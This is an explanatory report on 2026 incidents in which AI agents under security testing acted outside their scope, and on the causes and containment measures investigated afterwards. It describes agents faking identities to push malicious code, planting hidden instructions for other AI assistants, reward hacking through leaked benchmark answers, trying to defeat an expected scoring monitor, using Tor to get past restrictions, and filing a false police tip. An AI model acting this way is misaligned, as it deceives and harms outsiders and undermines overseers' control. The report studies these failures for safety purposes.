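Parts of that account don't fit with what the developers have published. Irregular attributes the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and treats the later disclosures as the same incident, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents and another challenge in the fourth. A matching name also doesn't explain a package on PyPI or a scan of 9,000 targets. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one.

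Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not yet commented publicly, although Irregular says it notified every relevant developer in late July. Irregular still did not say how many incidents there were in total.

Irregular's best defence is that the incidents were hard to detect. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It also says that a hacking test constantly sets off ordinary security tools, which makes it hard to judge whether an agent's attack is legitimate. But in a test that should be offline, any successful connection to a public address shows that something is wrong, whatever the agent is doing with it. Anthropic's large search began by looking for traces of such connections. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy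 TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it sold testing services.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the benchmark answers

News reports in August often grouped these incidents with one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, although Irregular had no part in that one. Frontier Security, a US start-up, disclosed the incident. The company was testing the model for defensive security work, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026).

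Frontier Security had built its test on Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, and the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, where developers store and share code. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes the company's finding that the model explored the network, noticed that GitHub was available, copied the benchmark's official repository and read the solution. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

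The agent did not attack anyone, so the damage was limited to the test result. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* attributes the case to an overly permissive list of approved sites. The network rules blocked most destinations, but one approved site also contained the answers. Anthropic's rule for approved destinations would have covered this case.

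### An open connection is not an escape

The Irregular cases had the same cause. The agents attacked practice machines, as they were supposed to, but no barrier separated those machines from the internet. Kimi K3 and OpenAI's July breach did not share this cause, and the OpenAI breach depended on flaws in the package server. Irregular stressed the distinction in a statement to Semafor, saying there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

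This is true, but it is a weak defence. The victims are no better off because the agent didn't have to escape. An agent needs the skill to find a flaw before it can escape, whereas with an open connection it needs only a reason to look around, and a target that doesn't respond can give it one.

Public discussion has tended to confuse escaping a sandbox with using an internet connection that the test environment already had. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described Meta's model as having "gained unauthorized internet access" and questioned the company's sandboxing and containment architecture. Those are fair questions for any developer, but a stronger sandbox would have done little in this case. Even if testers had moved every agent from a container into a virtual machine, the agents could still have used whatever connection that machine had.

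Finding out whether the environment was closed would have helped. According to Anthropic, carefully validating every internet path before the tests began and monitoring the logs while they ran could have revealed the problem sooner. Both firms could also have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Stricter defaults, such as those at METR's strict level, would also help, because people forget to check.

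Anthropic's instructions made the open connection more dangerous. Mythos 5 and the research model were told that they had no internet access, and both explained away evidence that they were online as part of a simulation. Anthropic thinks an accurate description of the connection might have changed how the models behaved, and that Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly set out the scope.

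The protections that might have made up for the mistake were off on purpose. Anthropic later found that the security filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the first three incidents.

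## What happened when agents were given internet access on purpose?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to trick strangers on the internet into accepting and running malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access deliberately, as it normally did in cybersecurity tests, whereas in the Irregular tests a connection had been left open by mistake. AISI had not expected the agents to use their access against people.

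Anthropic reported milder cases in October, including one in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic then cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although some tests are hard to run without it.

### What AISI's agents were told

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with one it already had. In each run, the agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data on the simulated network. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI says it gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools.

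AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond what the test permitted, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is high, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The rate might have been lower if no agent had had access to what earlier agents left behind.

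The agents knew their task, but AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report acknowledges that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The instructions also did not rule out social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

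AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, so that the agent wrongly concluded it could not solve the range without going out of scope. This made the problem worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and went out of scope anyway.

### Fake accounts and a malicious code change

In the most serious run, an agent based on Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software to reach whoever installs it. The agent picked an open-source project on GitHub and researched its maintainers. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

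As part of the same effort, the agent used a file-transfer service to send people messages and files, some of which carried harmful code. It also planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI believes the agent did all this to solve the range. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, leaves open how far the agent recognised that its targets were real people.

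The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

AISI says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, though it accepts that some of the actions had a limited effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true only if neither a volunteer's wasted time nor being lied to by a set of invented colleagues counts as harm.

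This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a powerful new model, though Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether the summer's incidents were. A government institute ran the test and published its own mistakes, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

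### An alert on the fourth day

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Within minutes, the staff running the test started reviewing the agent's activity. They found the malicious code change and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

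An hour is fast, especially compared with the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the test as it ran. Its general security tools picked up Tor because Tor traffic is unusual. An agent that opens a GitHub account and proposes a code change over an ordinary connection looks much like a programmer at work. If the agent had not needed Tor, AISI might have learned about the attack from the maintainer, or not at all.

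Testers who give an agent internet access on purpose also lose the simplest warning sign, which is a successful connection from a test that should be offline. They have to judge what the agent is doing with each connection instead.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, which was meant to separate the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI, and the agents reached GitHub over the connection they had been given. The isolation therefore protected the testers, but the people at the other end of the connection had only their own caution to protect them. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

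AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. That review was still to come in the autumn, when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote in AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, that they were sharing the transcripts with METR. The detailed accounts of the AISI incident therefore come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model, which worked closely together on their analyses. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's environments.

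### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases in four categories. Across these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

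Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it disclosed earlier. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because Anthropic names none of the organisations and leaves out many details. It says the organisations asked for this and that it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems.

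More is known about the police tip form, because the Philadelphia Police Department has commented on it publicly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, it reached a police page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the submission. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

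Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

The notification went to spam, and the police never passed the tip on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

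Before Anthropic found the tip, it had already described a likely reason for the delay. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its work on monitoring its own agents had overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample could easily leave out an invented tip in a test unrelated to security.

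The tip did far less damage than AISI's agents might have done, but it showed that the problem extends beyond cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's rules of 31 August covered those evaluations, which the company considered unusually likely to produce incidents because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Such rules would not have applied to Haiku 4.5, which wasn't trying to break into anything and faced no obstacle.

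In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". As worded, the suspension does not apply to Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, which the October report also discusses.

### The case for the live internet

Irregular makes the usual argument for live internet access in security tests, which is that real attackers have it. Without a connection, an agent may score below its real ability, and someone may release a model that is more dangerous than its results suggest.

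The case for internet access is even stronger in tests of how agents use the web, because the agent has to deal with the web itself. A replica contains only what its builders thought to put there. People building a practice web would probably include shops, forums and login pages, but they would be less likely to think of a form for murder witnesses. The people who wrote Haiku 4.5's instructions did not plan for one either. The police case is therefore also a reason to test on real pages, since customers will send agents to pages that nobody at the developer has considered.

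Live tests have also revealed behaviour that other tests missed. AISI says it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models showed in the Irregular tests.

These discoveries were unplanned, however. AISI opened the connection for realism and for downloads, and learned of the deception from a traffic alert. Anthropic found the police tip ten weeks late. Testers who want to use live access to learn how agents treat strangers need to watch closely enough to step in, and in July neither organisation was doing so.

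### The case against it

The people affected never agreed to take part. A maintainer of free software had to recognise and resist a campaign of fake accounts, so AISI's containment depended partly on that person's unpaid work. The police received false evidence in a homicide case. The organisations that agents broke into through Irregular's environments had not agreed either, and opening the connection deliberately would not have changed that.

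The police did not notice the false tip, so here too the testers could not rely on the victim to raise the alarm.

Anthropic points out that testers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times, so even rare misconduct will eventually affect someone. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs at AISI. One case is far too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held, a thousand runs would produce nearly 30 such cases.

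Live internet access can also distort the measurement it is meant to improve. AISI's later agents found accounts and files from earlier runs, so they faced a different challenge from the first agents. Kimi K3 found the benchmark's answers on GitHub. A score from a test on the open web depends partly on what is online that day, including anything other agents have left there.

AISI says it gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. That normally takes far less than an unrestricted connection, so many tests may not need one. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced.

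### Lists, copies and simulations

The simplest compromise is to allow access only to the destinations a test needs. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and after the incident it promised to add them to its cyber ranges. Testers there now have to justify internet access case by case. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has made this change, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations during this work and, at the time of publication, was resuming most of its work.

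Allowing the agent to reach only a short list of destinations would have stopped some of what happened in July, such as the traffic through Tor and probably the use of the file-transfer service. It might not have stopped the worst part, when the agent made fake accounts on GitHub and proposed malicious code there, because developers get many of their tools from GitHub, which makes it an obvious candidate for the list.

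In principle, a cached copy of the web avoids this, because nothing the agent types reaches the owners of the pages. Haiku 4.5 could have filled in a stored copy of the tip form without the police receiving anything. The drawback is that the pages go out of date and interactive services stop working. A tester can therefore see that an agent tried to submit a form, but not how it would have dealt with the reply.

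A system described as a "cache" can still pass requests on to live sites, which makes it a filtered internet connection. OpenAI's centrally controlled cache, for example, did not stop agents from creating a repository on Hugging Face in May.

Testers can also have a language model invent the internet's replies. Järviniemi and colleagues did this to study the July attack without endangering anyone. Their simulator had no internet access and made up responses to the agent's actions, based on the original transcripts. They also used simulated environments for a new test with 100 scenarios. This method is safe and inexpensive to repeat, but some models recognise that they are in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the attack because it did so too often for them to trust the results. If that is typical of newer models, simulations will be least useful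 for the models that testers most need to understand.

### Live access under supervision

Anthropic's August rules cover outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Cyber evaluations run without internet access by default. If an evaluator needs internet access, Anthropic works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its declared scope. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor that knows the scope must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run.

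Clear instructions make attacks less frequent but don't prevent all of them. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July attack in their simulator just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). They note that such instructions would normally appear in the prompt rather than in a summary. The improvement is large, but a 12% attack rate would still be far too high if the maintainer were real.

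Instructions have a further weakness on the open web, because the tester can't know in advance what the agent will come across. Haiku 4.5 had a list of prohibitions, but the list didn't cover the false tip.

Preventing harm therefore depends largely on monitoring. In a post on its follow-up study, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. With a live connection, a harmful action must be stopped before it reaches anyone, since AISI can't recall a message that a maintainer has already read. Anthropic reported in September that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its first incidents. Those incidents involved break-ins and malware, which are easier to tell apart from normal browsing than a short message typed into a public form. A month later, after finding the police tip, Anthropic switched off the connection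 until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch that kind of action too.

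## Why did the agents act outside their task?

Three explanations are plausible: the tests gave the agents impossible jobs and poor instructions, their training had rewarded bad habits, or the safeguards that normally restrain them were off. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Testers can repair a faulty test, and its faults need not affect users of the released model. A fault from training stays in the model after release. If the missing safeguards were to blame, the danger is mostly confined to testing, and released products should be fairly safe.

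Experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic ran afterwards suggest that both the tests and the training led agents to act outside their task. Agents running the same model often stopped when given clearer instructions, and the rate of harmful actions changed severalfold when a different model was put through the same test. The missing safeguards do more to explain why nothing stopped the agents than why they acted outside their task.

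### Tasks without a solution

Some of the flaws that agents have to exploit in ExploitGym can't be turned into a working attack, and the benchmark's developers could not always tell which. OpenAI checked its results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

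Some unsolved tasks may just be very hard. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended flaw, which is odd because impossible tasks should not outnumber unsolved ones. Some agents may have got the flag another way, since OpenAI's scoring program did not check the method.

An agent stops when it solves its task, so an agent with an impossible task can keep looking until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, and it gave some of them far larger budgets than its products allow. Two of Anthropic's four incidents also began when the practice target stopped working. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that every exercise has a solution.

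An impossible task alone was not enough to make agents act outside their task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so thousands of them probably had an unsolved task, yet only about 1,200 joined the board. Many of the others may never have found it. Customers also give agents impossible tasks by mistake, for example by asking for a file that doesn't exist, and they would expect the agent to report the problem.

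### Missing rules and a false statement

Anthropic's four prompts did not state a scope and falsely said that the agents had no internet access. Both problems could have misled the agents. The false statement was probably routine, since Anthropic says that most of its tests of this kind are offline and that it tells the model so.

Anthropic used resampling to find out how much the instructions mattered. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident just before a harmful step, change something in it, and let the model continue many times. They compare how often it takes the harmful step with and without the change. One weakness is that the transcript still contains the agent's earlier actions, including any misconduct, so the model may carry on in the same way.

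Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company with almost the same name as its practice target, responded strongly to rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives these results:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
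| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The agent already believed the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had. A sentence stating the task's scope would probably have prevented this incident, even with the connection open.

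Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package, was harder to stop. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the agent's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule in the opening prompt might work better because the agent would read it before going wrong. It might also work worse, because the agent would have read it about 1,400 actions before publishing the package.

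Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the description becomes false but the instruction still applies.

Poor instructions are a much weaker explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI made clear in its prompt that the agent should use only the specified flaw and that any other method would fail.

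### What OpenAI's agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scoring model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat the one they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

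The investigators examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. They also found the two main motives hard to tell apart, so the split between them is rough, but both were ways to get a passing score.

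The agents generally understood that they were breaking the rules. The investigators searched small samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials. Ethical concerns also stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, even though the email would have done far less harm than the break-in.

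A clearer prompt would not have helped much with agents that already knew the limits and ignored them for the sake of a score. Their training is a plausible cause. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

### Rewards for cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat, and this reward hacking can become a habit.

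OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded the models behind the attack for acting outside their task. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden program, copied the answer and received the reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

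OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mild, such as looking up answers on public websites. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure also became more common during one of the runs that produced the internal research model. OpenAI already knew what it was looking for when it did the review, and a rise during one run does not prove that the rewards caused it. But in the two examples, the models were rewarded for the same sort of behaviour that later got the agents into the package server.

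Broken tasks in training therefore let the model earn rewards by going around obstacles, and broken tasks in testing gave it a reason to do so again. Repairing only the tests would not remove the tendency it learned in training.

Anthropic directly tested the link between reward hacking and attacks. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 of the company's training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then put this model and eight of its ordinary models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The task had no honest solution, and the prompt ruled out unrelated flaws. Anthropic made the simulated attack easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness rather than its skill.

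The model with the flawed training attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. In other simulations, it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons.

This experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to attack outsiders. It is weaker evidence that this happened at OpenAI, because Anthropic trained its model only on flawed environments, whereas normal training mixes them with sound ones. Flawed environments are not rare in normal training, however. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments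 in use for longer.

Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked in the simulation, even though it had already attacked real systems. Either the simulation missed something that mattered, or Mythos 5 had a different problem from OpenAI's agents.

### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic viewed its incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models repeatedly wrote that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing the task even when this could cause harm.

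The evidence for bias comes mostly from Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results that the agent had received during the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but the agent had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

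The first of these comparisons seems unfair to the agent, because Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access, while the copies saw each result without that background. A person given the same false assurance would also have mistaken many real systems for imitations. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% must therefore come from the prompt, but the prompt can't explain why the agent became more certain that the systems were imitations as the evidence against this grew.

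Recklessness is harder to attribute to the prompt. Researchers replayed the episode and, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, as it had without the added signs. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

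The internal research model looks better by comparison because it always admitted at least some bias when researchers questioned its reasoning about whether the internet was real. But it reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of its checks, so its mistake was not just bad luck.

Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

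An outside judgement would be useful here, but METR had not published its investigation of the four incidents by early December 2026. In October, METR published a related paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, so it can't replace the investigation.

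### The same scenario with different models

Replays start from mistakes the tested agent didn't make, so Anthropic also built new simulations that started from scratch. In one, the agent worked on a simulated internet and received a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

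Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. All three faced the same sort of badly built test, so most of the difference must come from the models.

These figures don't show steady progress. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and its successors are better mainly by comparison.

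Anthropic warns against reading the rates as predictions. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

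The problem also occurred in ordinary programming tasks, not just hacking exercises. When an agent could not finish a task without crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training explains most of these differences, but has not confirmed it.

Anthropic attributes part of Mythos 5's behaviour to leaving out training exercises in which the model faced a genuine obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with these exercises and one without. It chose the version without them because staff found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

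A later experiment supports this. Researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is more biased. The exercises appear to reduce the bias, but they don't show where it came from. Mild forms of it turned up in about 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training attempts and did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards were probably not encouraging it directly. OpenAI, by contrast, found that probing increased.

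Training in simulated environments may also have contributed. Models spend much of their training on imitation websites and applications, where it is correct to conclude that nothing is real. In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. A model that has learned to assume it is in a simulation when unsure may do the same on the real internet.

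### What the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI's strongest evidence on safeguards is its preliminary finding that the set-up of a released product, its coding tool Codex, could cut attacks outside the task to less than 1% of the baseline. That set-up differed from the baseline in the software around the model and in the standing instructions, which encourage the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harm. Neither set-up used filters that block dangerous requests. The result therefore partly reflects the instructions, and it supports the view that bare research prompts were a large part of the problem.

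The filters that would have blocked Anthropic's first three incidents are less informative. They would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the opening instructions described a hacking exercise. The agent would have done no harm because the test would hardly have begun, so this is no evidence of how the same model would behave in a job that the filters allow.

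Anthropic also tested a safeguard that judges each action separately and blocks the dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the attacks, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked very much like a normal exercise. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way after a block. Anthropic thinks the safeguard would still have stopped it in most cases.

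None of this shows how a model behaves when its safeguards fail. An attacker may get past them, or an employee may run the model without them, leaving only the model's own training. OpenAI also does not give the baseline for its figure. If a reduction to 1% had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. A reduction that large might have kept the message board from forming, but OpenAI's experiment did not test that.

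Missing filters don't produce this behaviour by themselves either. Five of the seven models that AISI tested without filters in July never went out of scope. The sample is small, but the result fits with Anthropic's simulations, in which the rates varied widely between models in the same scenario.

Even when testers have to remove the filters, they could keep the instructions about scope, which forbid attacks on third parties but still let the agent attack its target. The Codex result suggests that keeping these instructions could remove much of the risk, if they rather than the software account for most of the effect. OpenAI has not published separate figures for the two.

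## Can ordinary isolation hold current agents?

A well-built sandbox should contain an agent regardless of what leads it outside its task. After the incidents of summer 2026, people disagreed about why sandboxes had failed to do this. Many security practitioners blamed familiar engineering errors that standard security practice would have prevented. Some AI safety researchers thought the deeper problem was that agents are gaining skill faster than developers can strengthen their test environments.

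Most of the incidents fit the practitioners' account. But newer models can break into a well-defended network that a model from the summer could not, so a test environment that contained agents in July may no longer do so.

### The case for engineering error

People who build agents for security work say agents were escaping tests long before 2026. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* collects several examples from the Black Hat conference in August. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, described one from 2019, when a co-founder was running a prototype on his home network. The agent found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it move beyond the home network and scan other systems. Antani accused the leading AI developers of "fear-mongering".

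Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, described a similar incident in a basic capture-the-flag exercise. The agent tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting the exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. Armadin learned to give its agents rules of engagement and more context. Both men advise companies to treat an agent like an insider threat, an employee who might misuse their access, by limiting its permissions and logging everything it does. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that other experts also think familiar security and policy measures can largely control these models.

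Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, made more specific criticisms of OpenAI to The Stack, a technology news site. He argued that agents never needed access to a package server, since a person or a separate agent could fetch the software and put it in a store that the sandbox could only read. A read-only store would have removed the route that OpenAI's agents used in July. Keirstead added that high-security tests normally run behind a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. He also thought that OpenAI had not been monitoring the environment at all, which was too harsh. OpenAI's tools did raise an alert in June, but the responders let the run continue.

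OpenAI had thought hard about the sandbox itself. The Stack describes a public talk on the subject that its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave on 1 July, ten days before the breach of Hugging Face. Bhardwaj favoured small virtual machines over containers and warned that a model might attack its sandbox in an "overzealous" attempt to help. But the agents got out through the shared server next to the sandboxes, where OpenAI had been much less careful.

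The practitioners sell security products, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as one they already know how to solve. Their stories also show that knowing about the problem isn't enough. Xbow, a company whose agents probe clients' systems with permission, forgot to switch on its guardrails during a lab test about seven months before the July incidents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the agent got into a system, took login details and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace.

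### The case that agents are outgrowing their environments

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle." The argument, as given in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, is that developers can harden a sandbox, but their agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motives as the ones in July, they will search as hard as they can for any remaining holes.

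Cotra argues that better sandboxes won't be enough while models are still motivated to cheat. She wants enforced, industry-wide minimum standards to remove that motive.

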